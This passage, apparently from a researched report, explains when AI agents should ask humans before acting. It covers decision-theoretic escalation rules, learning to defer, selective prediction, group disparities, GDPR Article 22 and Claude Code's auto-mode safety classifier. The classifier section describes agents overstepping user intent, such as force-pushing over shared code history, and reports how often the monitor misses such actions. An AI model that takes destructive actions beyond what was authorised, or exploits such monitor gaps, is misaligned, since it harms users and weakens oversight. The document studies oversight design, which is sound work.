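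The unused database shows why both amounts matter. Suppose deleting it would save $3,600 over the next year, but there is a 5% chance that the tax job still reads from it, in which case the company would lose $200,000. The expected value of deleting it without asking is 0.95 × $3,600 − 0.05 × $200,000, or −$6,580. An agent that can't reach anybody should therefore leave the database alone, even though deleting it would turn out well 95% of the time. Compared with leaving it alone, asking gains $3,420 on average (0.95 × $3,600). Under Chow's rule, which compares asking only with acting, the gain would be about $10,000. Agents often have a harmless option like leaving the database alone, which makes a human's answer worth less than the possible damage suggests.

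Waiting carries no penalty in this game, so the robot has a reason to wait even when the choice is about tea. Subtracting a penalty for asking from the benefit of waiting gives a rule for escalation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) relates comparisons of this kind to the value of information, a concept from decision theory for which it cites Howard (1966).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

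### When the human can be wrong

So far we have assumed that the human always knows the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, even if something may be wrong with the car.

Suppose the helper is right with probability q. Asking then costs A plus (1 − q) × L for the helper's own errors, while acting still costs (1 − p) × L. The agent should ask when

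p < q − A / L

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this threshold for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. The threshold applies at the last step before the small model answers. With a perfect helper, q is 1 and the formula becomes Chow's. If an error is a thousand times as bad as asking a question, an agent with a perfect helper needs to be 99.9% confident to act without asking. With a helper who is right 95% of the time, it needs to be only 94.9% confident. An agent that is 96% sure therefore shouldn't hand the decision to this second helper however high the stakes are, although under the stakes rule it would.

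The formula must use the helper's reliability on the kind of case the agent finds hard, which can be much lower than the helper's average. Shaikh tested two coding models on 257 programming tasks, of which the smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger 80.9%. But the larger model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. Humans may share fewer of a model's blind spots than another model does, but their accuracy on the difficult cases may still be lower than their average.

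#### Learning where the human is weak

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) propose learning to defer, which trains a model to take the human's weaknesses into account. They prove that the ordinary reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every question. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is poor at detecting the kind without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide.

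The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using other models with some extra information in place of the human. In one test, they made this stand-in unreliable on one group, younger defendants or male patients, by reversing 30% of its predictions there. This left it less accurate overall than the model it was meant to help. The best combinations of the two still beat either alone, because the trained model passed on more cases where the stand-in was reliable and fewer where it wasn't. No real people took part, and their weaknesses may be harder to learn than a fixed error rate for one group.

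Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when asking a human carries no penalty, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the model's highest probability is no greater than the human's chance of being right on that case. They trained one model both to classify and to defer, and compared it with a simpler method that estimates the model's and the human's reliability separately. One test used small photographs in ten categories, with human answers taken from online workers' labels. These were about 95% accurate on average, but only 91% on cats.

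| Method | Accuracy of model and human together | Share of pictures passed to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to classify and defer together | 96.3% | 48% |
| Separate estimates of reliability | 95.1% | 21% |

The better method asked about 28 more pictures in every hundred and avoided 1.2 more errors, or roughly 23 extra questions per error avoided. By Chow's reasoning, the extra questions are worthwhile only if one error is worse than 23 questions. Mozannar and Sontag note that a penalty for asking is easy to add, but this comparison didn't include one.

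Handing cases to a fair human doesn't guarantee a fair result either. In another of their tests, on flagging offensive tweets, the model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated human, but it rose to 0.449 when the system compared the two confidence estimates to choose who decided.

In later work on learning to defer, the system also chooses which of several experts to ask. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the training methods this later work inherited aren't guaranteed to find an error-free division of labor, even when one exists among the rules a model can learn.

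#### Which mistakes the human makes

All these rules count errors, but the human's errors may cost more than the agent's. In the phone contract example, the agent is right 97.7% of the time. If the office manager knows the right answer but randomly ticks the wrong box on one question in a hundred, the manager is right more often. Yet following the manager's answers instead of the agent's loses $11.68 per question, before counting the $5. This is because the agent mostly errs when the contracts are close, so its average error costs about $373, while the manager's slips happen regardless of the gap and cost about $2,000 each. For the lease, the same slips lose about $11,680 per question.

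The agent's options for the party venue are nearly tied, and a person who answers wrongly 1% of the time lowers the value of an answer only from $399 to $391. Near-ties are therefore the safest questions to put to a careless person, which counts in favor of the margin rule.

Human error matters less if people mainly make mistakes when little depends on the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a "noisily rational" human with a formula where the chance of a mistake falls quickly as the loss from it grows. Suppose a manager picks the worse phone contract 12% of the time when the gap between the two is $200, and almost never when it is $1,000. The manager's answer is then still worth about $7.50, nearly as much as a perfect one.

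Whether a high-stakes question is worth asking can thus depend on what kind of mistakes the person makes. Someone who thinks harder about bigger decisions is a good safeguard, but someone who clicks at random once in a hundred times can do more harm than good, and someone who approves everything adds only the cost of asking. The agent can guard against random slips by asking again whenever the person overrules a choice it was confident in. If slips on the two questions are independent, this brings the value of asking about the phone contracts back to about $8, and the agent needs the second question only about 3% of the time.

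### Asking before it is too late

An agent that works in many steps also has to decide when to ask. If it waits, it may find evidence that makes the question unnecessary, but it may also spend effort on work that will fail.

Shaikh studied this in a 40-step simulation in which the helper was right 90% of the time and the penalty for asking was 15% of the penalty for an error. At the last step, the best threshold for asking was 0.90 − 0.15, or 0.75. At earlier steps it was far lower, between 0.02 and 0.08, because each further step carried little penalty and gave the agent more information. A simpler rule that compared only "ask now" with "finish alone" asked at the first step in 62% of cases. Overall, it asked in 68% of cases and got 93.4% right, while the best policy asked in 40% and got 96.0% right.

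The agent can wait to ask here because a wrong step does no harm until it gives its final answer. Lin and colleagues stress that an agent that acts on the world may take an irreversible step before then, and a human's answer would come too late to help. Asking about the database is worth $3,420 before the deletion and nothing afterwards. The agent can read the logs and make a backup without asking, but it should ask before it deletes anything.

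For the same reason, a high risk of failure isn't always a good reason to ask. Lin and colleagues describe two agents that are equally likely to fail. One could recover after a quick clarifying question, but the other has gone too far for any answer to help. A threshold on risk would escalate both or neither. They argue that Chow's rule is correct when the only alternative to acting has a fixed value, as when a system refuses to read a character, and that this condition can stop holding partway through a long task.

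### What close calls teach an agent

An answer can also improve later decisions. Asking about the tea was a waste for one order because the answer was worth $0.40, but an office buys tea repeatedly. If the answer stays the same, the question pays for itself after 13 orders, but if the favorite brand depends on who is in the office that week, the answer is useless by the next order.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that people reveal more about their preferences when they decide under uncertainty than when the right choice is obvious. Nobody would quarantine a traveler whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so that decision reveals nothing about the preferences of the person making it. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the person weighs public health against freedom of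 movement.

Their analysis covers someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision, such as a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a possible heart attack. A doctor who minimizes expected losses treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, and that threshold reflects how bad the doctor considers each kind of mistake. An observer who knows the probabilities can find it by looking for the point where the decisions switch. To locate the threshold to within ε, with a chance δ of failure, it is enough to see

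n = ln(2/δ) / (k·ε)

decisions, where k measures how common cases near the threshold are. If cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, k is 1, and locating the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 74 decisions. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If every case is obvious, no number of decisions is enough.

An agent could use a human's answers to learn how bad they consider each kind of mistake, which its escalation rule must take into account. Suppose the office manager approves deleting unused files when there is a 2% risk that somebody needs them, but refuses at 4%. The agent can infer that the manager considers losing a needed file between 24 and 49 times as bad as keeping a useless one. It would learn far less from approvals of plainly safe deletions.

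Laidlaw and Russell analyze decisions that people make anyway, and they warn that asking people about abstract choices can give biased answers. They also assume that the person applies a consistent rule, though the person may ignore some of the evidence. That assumption is strong for close calls, since people often reverse a slight preference when asked again, as the retest of chatbot comparisons showed. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such inconsistency, and in that model an answer at a tie still gives about five times as much information about the gap in scores as one at 95% confidence. This advantage disappears if people settle near-ties by picking whichever option is listed first, because their answers then depend on the order of the options.

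## How well does asking on low confidence catch errors?

The margin rule is useful only if an agent makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. Researchers have studied this for decades as selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and abstains otherwise. Most of their tests use photographs or factual questions, but in a few, the model predicts which of two options people prefer, which is closer to what the margin rule does.

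### Plotting error against coverage

Suppose an agent predicts what the office manager would pick in ten small purchases, and the manager then checks all ten. In order of confidence, the results are:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

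Without asking, the agent gets three of the ten wrong. If it hands over its least confident case, it gets two of the other nine wrong, and so on up the list. With a perfect ranking, the agent would hand over the three wrong predictions first.

| Cases handed over | Coverage | Error rate on the rest | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 22% | 22% |
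| 2 | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The agent's first three questions catch two of its three errors. The next four catch none, because the agent was 95% confident in its remaining error. After all seven questions, the error rate among the decisions it still makes alone is higher than when it asked nobody.

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The curve's average height is a common summary of how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Over the ten coverages from 10% to 100%, the average is 19% for this agent and would be 6% if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. "Risk" usually means the share of answers that are wrong, so ordering an unwanted box of pens counts as much as deleting a database.

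The term comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, who analyzed how much accuracy a system can gain by reducing coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to modern image classifiers. They pointed out that the penalties Chow's rule needs for errors and for questions are hard to set for, say, a car's autopilot that hands control back to the driver. In their method, the operator instead sets the highest acceptable error rate, and an algorithm finds a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability. On small photographs in ten categories, a network that was about 93.5% accurate made only 0.9% errors on the 79% of pictures it kept. Declining to classify the other fifth caught roughly nine in ten errors, although the network had nearly three quarters of those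 declined pictures right.

### Order matters more than the number

A real curve can fall short of the perfect one for several reasons. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the shortfall into five parts:

- answers that nobody could predict from the input
- a model too weak for the task
- confidence scores that put the cases in the wrong order
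- chance variation in small samples
- imperfect training, and new data that differ from the old

With preferences the first part may be large, since people who compare the same two options again often change their minds.

Fixing an agent's calibration usually does little to improve the curve. Suppose operators find the agent overconfident and scale all its figures down, so that 0.95 becomes 0.85 and 0.66 becomes 0.60. The ten purchases stay in the same order, so the agent still hands over the same three first. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but not the ranking. The correction doesn't help an operator who can answer exactly three questions, but an operator who sets the threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the burden of questions still needs it, because it changes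 how many cases fall below the threshold.

A better measure of confidence can change which answers are withheld. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on factual questions. When they measured confidence by the probability the model gave the words of its answer, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they used semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong at the same coverage. Semantic entropy therefore withheld far fewer correct answers, although sampling takes more computing.

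Comparing two models' accuracy is meaningful only at the same coverage, the share of questions each answers. Zhang and colleagues describe one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so the first may only look more careful.

#### Teaching a model to decline

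Developers can also train a model to decline questions. TruthRL, for example, rewards a right answer with 1 point, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. When both answered the same share of questions, the TruthRL model made fewer errors than the original model with an external threshold for declining. But Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of its refusals were on questions the original model had got wrong, which was no better than refusals based on semantic entropy, so its advantage came from giving better answers.

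They therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and applied the confidence threshold outside the model. With the best overall measure of confidence, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, this method produced slightly fewer errors on average than TruthRL and left coverage adjustable. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for refusing changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, so an operator could not easily make the model more cautious that way.

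The difference was largest for Qwen3-8B, the only model in the study built to reason at length before answering. At TruthRL's coverage, the outside threshold had an error rate 5 points lower on average. Another method, R-Tuning, trains a model on examples labeled "I don't know". After this training, the reasoning model answered 60% of one set of trivia questions, with an error rate of 19%. At the same coverage, the original model with a threshold on semantic entropy had an error rate below 9%. These results are evidence against relying on a small reasoning model's own refusals, but a single model tested on short factual questions can't establish this for reasoning models in general.

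Accuracy training raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made one model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator who switches to a more accurate model should therefore measure the curve again before keeping the old threshold.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) comes close to testing the margin rule. It has a language model predict which of two answers to a request people prefer. The model's verdict counts only if its confidence is above a threshold, and the threshold comes with a guarantee about how often people will agree with the verdicts that count.

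The method sets the threshold using about 500 comparisons that people have already judged and a chosen target, such as at most 10% disagreement. It starts with a very strict threshold of 0.999 and counts how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it. From that count, it calculates the highest plausible value for the true disagreement rate. If this upper limit is within the target, the method lowers the threshold a little and repeats the check. Once the limit exceeds the target, the method stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

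Suppose 200 comparisons are above the threshold and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold can go lower. Suppose lowering it puts 300 comparisons above it, with 27 disagreements. The observed rate of 9% is still below the target, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so the procedure stops. Because the procedure uses the upper limit instead of the observed rate, the true disagreement rate should exceed the target in no more than one calibration in ten.

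The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves few cases above the threshold. The probability that GPT-4 assigned to its own verdict was a poor measure. On one benchmark, GPT-4 agreed with people 72% of the time, and its confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues did better by simulating several people. They showed the model a few choices made by one person, asked for a verdict, repeated this with other people's choices and averaged the results. Confidence was low when the simulated people disagreed. With five simulated people, the average error in confidence fell below 10 percentage points.

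They ran each test 1,000 times with different calibration samples:

| Comparisons | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

Setting GPT-4's confidence threshold at 0.85 for the chatbot answers, as if its confidence were accurate, kept 95% of the comparisons but met the 85% target in only one run in a thousand. Many agent designs use a fixed confidence threshold, and this result is a good reason to check such a threshold against human choices first.

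In the paper's title, "escalate" means passing a comparison from a cheap model to a more expensive one, rather than to a person. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the comparison gets no verdict. An office agent would hand these cases to a person. GPT-4 without a confidence threshold agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. In the test with an 85% agreement target, the system left 37 of every 100 comparisons undecided and made about 12 fewer disagreements than GPT-4. If a person decided those 37, and their answers counted as right by definition, the system would ask about three questions for each disagreement it avoided.

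People also agreed less about the cases the system declined to judge. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each chatbot comparison again. On average, 90% sided with the majority when the system had given a verdict, compared with 82% when it had declined. Groups that small would average 69% to 75% if everyone answered at random. The system was therefore declining choices that people disagree about, as the margin rule is supposed to, but one person's answer to such a choice is less likely to match the majority's.

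The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate the threshold. Jung and colleagues calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met the target more than 90% of the time. That was a mild change, because the requests came from the same website. The guarantee holds only on average, so all permitted disagreements could fall on one kind of request or one group of people.

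### Fixing the share of questions in advance

Some operators don't know how much harm an error does or what error rate to demand, but know that their staff can review one case in ten. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, start from such a fixed share. They take a model that already ranks items and estimate, for each pair, the probability that the first is better, that the second is better, and that the two are tied. They then sort a sample of pairs by confidence and set the threshold so that the chosen share falls below it, which requires no human judgments. They prove that, for any fixed share, the best pairs to hand over are those with the highest expected loss. These are the pairs with the lowest confidence when every error counts the same and the ranker always picks the most likely outcome.

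On four collections of ranked documents, most of them search results, the share of pairs handed over was within about 0.2 percentage points of the planned share. The model's accuracy on the remaining pairs rose as that share grew from 1% to 30%. Entropy, a common measure of doubt, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the three outcomes. With the Bradley–Terry model, using entropy to choose which pairs to hand over gave worse results than choosing them at random.

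Counting a tie as an answer changes which cases are close. If the agent is 90% sure that the two meeting rooms are equally good, its confidence is 0.90, and it can book either without asking a needless question. The doubtful pairs are those where the agent can't tell whether the options are tied or one is better. This requires the agent to have learned from people who could record a tie, which is rare.

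Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that they assume humans can correctly break ties when asked. The kidney study described earlier makes that doubtful, at least for hard moral choices, since many participants preferred a coin flip to giving an answer. Ferrara and colleagues also leave out items unlike anything in the training data. Such an item can score far above the alternative, and the system then won't ask a human because the margin is wide.

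### Confident errors and who bears them

A model that reads chest X-rays can be confidently wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung by inserting a chest tube, so most X-rays that show the fluid also show a tube or similar device. A model trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis and treatment. An agent that escalates only when in doubt would fail to escalate many of these cases.

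Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this and four other datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. As the models handed over more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less than for the others or fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, handing over half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a test of recognizing hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell, and the model was wrong about people in that group more often when it was more confident.

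Asking on low confidence can help one group and hurt another, as an example with a signed score shows. The score is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a well-served group the curve is centered on 1, so the model is right 84% of the time. In a badly served group it is centered on −0.25, so the model is right 40% of the time. If the model hands a human every case with a score between −1 and 1, its accuracy on the rest rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 32% in the second, where most of the remaining cases are confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves including this one, handing over more cases raises accuracy on the rest if the model was initially right more than half the time in that group, and lowers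 it otherwise.

Training models to do about equally well in every group before any confidence threshold was applied reduced the problem. Abstaining on low-confidence cases then raised accuracy in all groups. This training requires a group label for each example, which developers often don't have.

A model can also be less confident about some groups, so that their cases go to humans more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that doubt tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, where abstention can amplify existing disparities. One answer is to set a separate error limit for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, and observes that a group with a higher error rate will then always get fewer automatic answers. In an office with such limits, staff whose wishes the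 agent predicts badly would get fewer wrong orders but wait longer for someone to approve the right ones.

The imbalance doesn't appear everywhere. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will do on mathematics questions and set them to abstain on 20% of predictions. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and students who gave no gender. It was higher for older students (22–29% in school years 9 to 11, compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8), most likely because they get harder questions. Even when abstention rates are equal, confident errors could be more common in one group.

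### Warnings in a long task

All the tests so far concern a single answer, but an agent may take fifty steps before it finishes. A check at the end can come too late, as with the database, and a check at each step doesn't show how likely the whole task is to succeed.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent takes 20 steps and is 98% confident at each. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If errors always occur together, because one misreading makes every later step wrong, the chance is 98%. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, it is 60%. The agent's confidence at each step is the same in all three cases, so under a margin rule with a threshold of 0.95 it never asks. Lin and colleagues make this point formally and add that agents' errors tend to be linked, since each step builds on the agent's own earlier output.

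They also measured confidence partway through real runs, using four models and tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Agents also became overconfident late in a run, but averaging across all the steps hid this. An operator who tests an agent's confidence on short tasks may therefore set a threshold that fails on long ones, and there is often more work to lose late in a task.

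### Do people do better on the cases a model finds hard?

Handing over a doubtful case catches an error only if the human gets it right. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is far away or camouflaged. On ordinary pictures, individual volunteers were 96% accurate and the model 97%. The researchers then showed 198 people recruited online 80 pictures that the model had been unsure about, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half.

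The participants were right on 58.4% of these pictures without any message about the model, and on 61.9% when they saw a note that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked. Showing the model's guess made people less accurate overall.

Part of the drop from 96% comes from the choice of pictures, and the volunteers may have been more skilled. But people tended to struggle with the same pictures as the model. Without seeing its guess, they were right on 66% of the pictures it had got right and about 50% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. When they saw the model's wrong guess, their accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

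Here the human is right 62% of the time and the agent half the time, so by the rule for a fallible helper, a question is worthwhile only when the burden of asking it is less than 12% of the harm from an error. Using the volunteers' overall accuracy of 96% instead would make that limit almost four times as high.

People may also draw conclusions from the handover itself. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, so the clinicians had to decide on three treatments. They did three cases alone, then six with an AI that rated each disease separately. Half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the AI hid the wrong predictions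 and a few right ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

On the decisions where the AI was unreliable, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but the clinicians still missed more needed ones than when they worked alone, even though the system hid every wrong prediction, which no real confidence measure could do. The clinicians had also ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with a visible rating may have come to mind more easily.

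The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the difference. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than when working alone, compared with 13 points more for the others. People may learn to interpret deferrals correctly with experience, though those who had used the tools also differed from the others in age, sex and profession.

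Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message helped, but in the clinical study it led to more missed treatments. One likely reason is that people viewing the camera pictures had a single question they had to answer, whereas the clinicians saw a form that the AI had partly filled in. An office agent will often produce something similar, such as a supply order with nine lines completed and the line for paper left for the manager. If the manager takes the blank line to mean that no paper is needed, the office will run out even though the agent correctly recognized its own doubt.

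## Can a system judge in advance how much damage is possible?

A stakes rule can catch the confident mistakes that a margin rule lets through, but only if a person or a program can estimate the damage before the agent acts. Designers make this estimate in several ways, which often give different results for the same action.

### Five measures of stakes

The simplest measure is a fixed list of actions that need approval, such as deletions and payments. A money limit is nearly as simple. Other measures are whether anyone can undo the action and whether it affects shared systems or other people beyond the user's own workspace. A language model can also estimate the possible damage case by case.

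Here is how the first four measures would sort some invented office decisions:

| Decision | On a list of deletions and payments | Over $5,000 | Nobody can undo it | Reaches beyond the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the unused database | ask | act | ask | ask |
| Email new opening hours to 2,000 customers | act | act | ask | ask |
| Pay the monthly payroll | ask | ask | act | ask |
| Delete the agent's own rough notes | ask | act | ask | act |

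No two columns match. The money limit doesn't flag the database because deleting it spends nothing. The list leaves out the email because whoever wrote it thought only of deletions and payments. The reversibility test doesn't flag the payroll, since the company could recover most of a wrong payment, but it does make the agent ask before deleting rough notes that nobody will want back.

Ordinary software can enforce a list from outside the model. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk actions freely, notifies an operator when it takes medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking high-risk ones. A gateway checks the tier before any action runs, so a model that underestimates the risk of a deletion still can't carry it out alone. The middle tier suits actions that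 somebody can undo soon afterwards, because a notification takes less attention than a request for approval.

But a list can only partly account for circumstances. Deleting a table from a test copy is routine, while the same command on the live system could be a disaster. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond when a coding agent requests permission. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. A list of actions can record some of the risk, but it can't record whether an action fits the task, because that depends on what the user wants.

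A model can use all these circumstances in its estimate, but the estimate depends on what the model knows. An agent that doesn't know about the yearly tax job will conclude that deleting the database risks nothing. The same missing fact makes both its damage estimate and its confidence wrong, so a stakes rule based on that estimate adds no protection. A list that includes "delete a database" would still stop the agent.

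### An effects test in European law

Some laws also require human involvement based on how a decision affects people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, such as scoring a person from their data.

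*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the regulation's own examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Rejecting job applicants would fall under the article, while ordering paper would not. The article applies regardless of the machine's confidence, so it covers a hiring model that is 99% sure of its rejections just as much as one that guesses.

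There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In those cases, human review may come only after the automated decision, which is soon enough to reverse a refused loan but too late to save a deleted database. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities add that a reviewer who approves every result without assessing it doesn't count as human involvement.

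The wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would replace the right with a statement of when automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies automate decisions needed for a contract even if a human could have made them. The data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi, an early draft by the member states seems to have dropped the changes to Article 22.

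The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament hasn't settled its own, and Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* reported on 23 November that the final negotiations had not begun. The original wording therefore still applies in the EU. The UK replaced its version in February 2026 and now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except those involving especially sensitive data such as health records.

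### How Claude Code sorts actions

The programming agent Claude Code combines several measures of stakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a setting that replaces most requests for approval with automatic checks. The checks have three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run freely. So do actions the user has specifically allowed, though the setting suspends broad permissions that would let the agent run any program.
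2. The agent may edit files inside the current project, because version control, which stores earlier versions of files, lets the user review the changes.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The first tier is a list, the second relies on reach and reversibility, and the third is a model's case-by-case estimate. The second tier can miss permanent damage inside the project, because version control can restore only what somebody has saved to it. If an agent overwrites an afternoon's uncommitted edits, they can't be recovered.

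The classifier is a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive excuse. It compares each action with more than twenty rules, which cover harms such as permanent data loss, weakened security and changes to shared resources. It then checks for exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists as required, and for evidence that the user authorized the action.

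This happens in two passes. A quick first pass, with instructions to block when in doubt, clears most actions. Flagged actions get a slower second pass in which the model reasons before deciding. If the second pass also blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The agent stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

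| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Whether the second pass is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose one action in a thousand overreaches. Over 10,000 actions, the second pass prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more overreaching action. It is worthwhile if each extra miss does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. A needless block usually leads to a single retry, and if each retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours. Saving that time is worth one more overreaching action in a hobby project, but probably not in a company's live database. Anthropic warns that the setting is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes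 systems. Human review isn't always careful, though. Salerno and colleagues cite a trial in which people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

#### Seeing the danger and misreading consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In another example, the classifier treats a single earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

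In these mistakes, the stakes rule estimated the damage correctly but wrongly predicted what the user would want, which is the job of a learned preference. Anthropic also tried a classifier that judged actions without reading the user's messages. It missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A classifier that reads the messages avoids those needless blocks but can misread what the user wrote. Anthropic tried to fix the misreadings by changing the classifier's instructions, but no change it tried helped more than it hurt.

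Article 22 has a similar weak point, because explicit consent lifts the restriction and somebody must then establish what the person consented to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A refusal can be ambiguous too, because the user may be rejecting one command or the whole approach.

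Under Chow's rule, the agent should be more certain that it has consent when more damage is possible. "Clean up the PR" is probably enough permission to rename a file, but the agent should overwrite shared history only if the user specifically asks for that.

### Damage below the threshold

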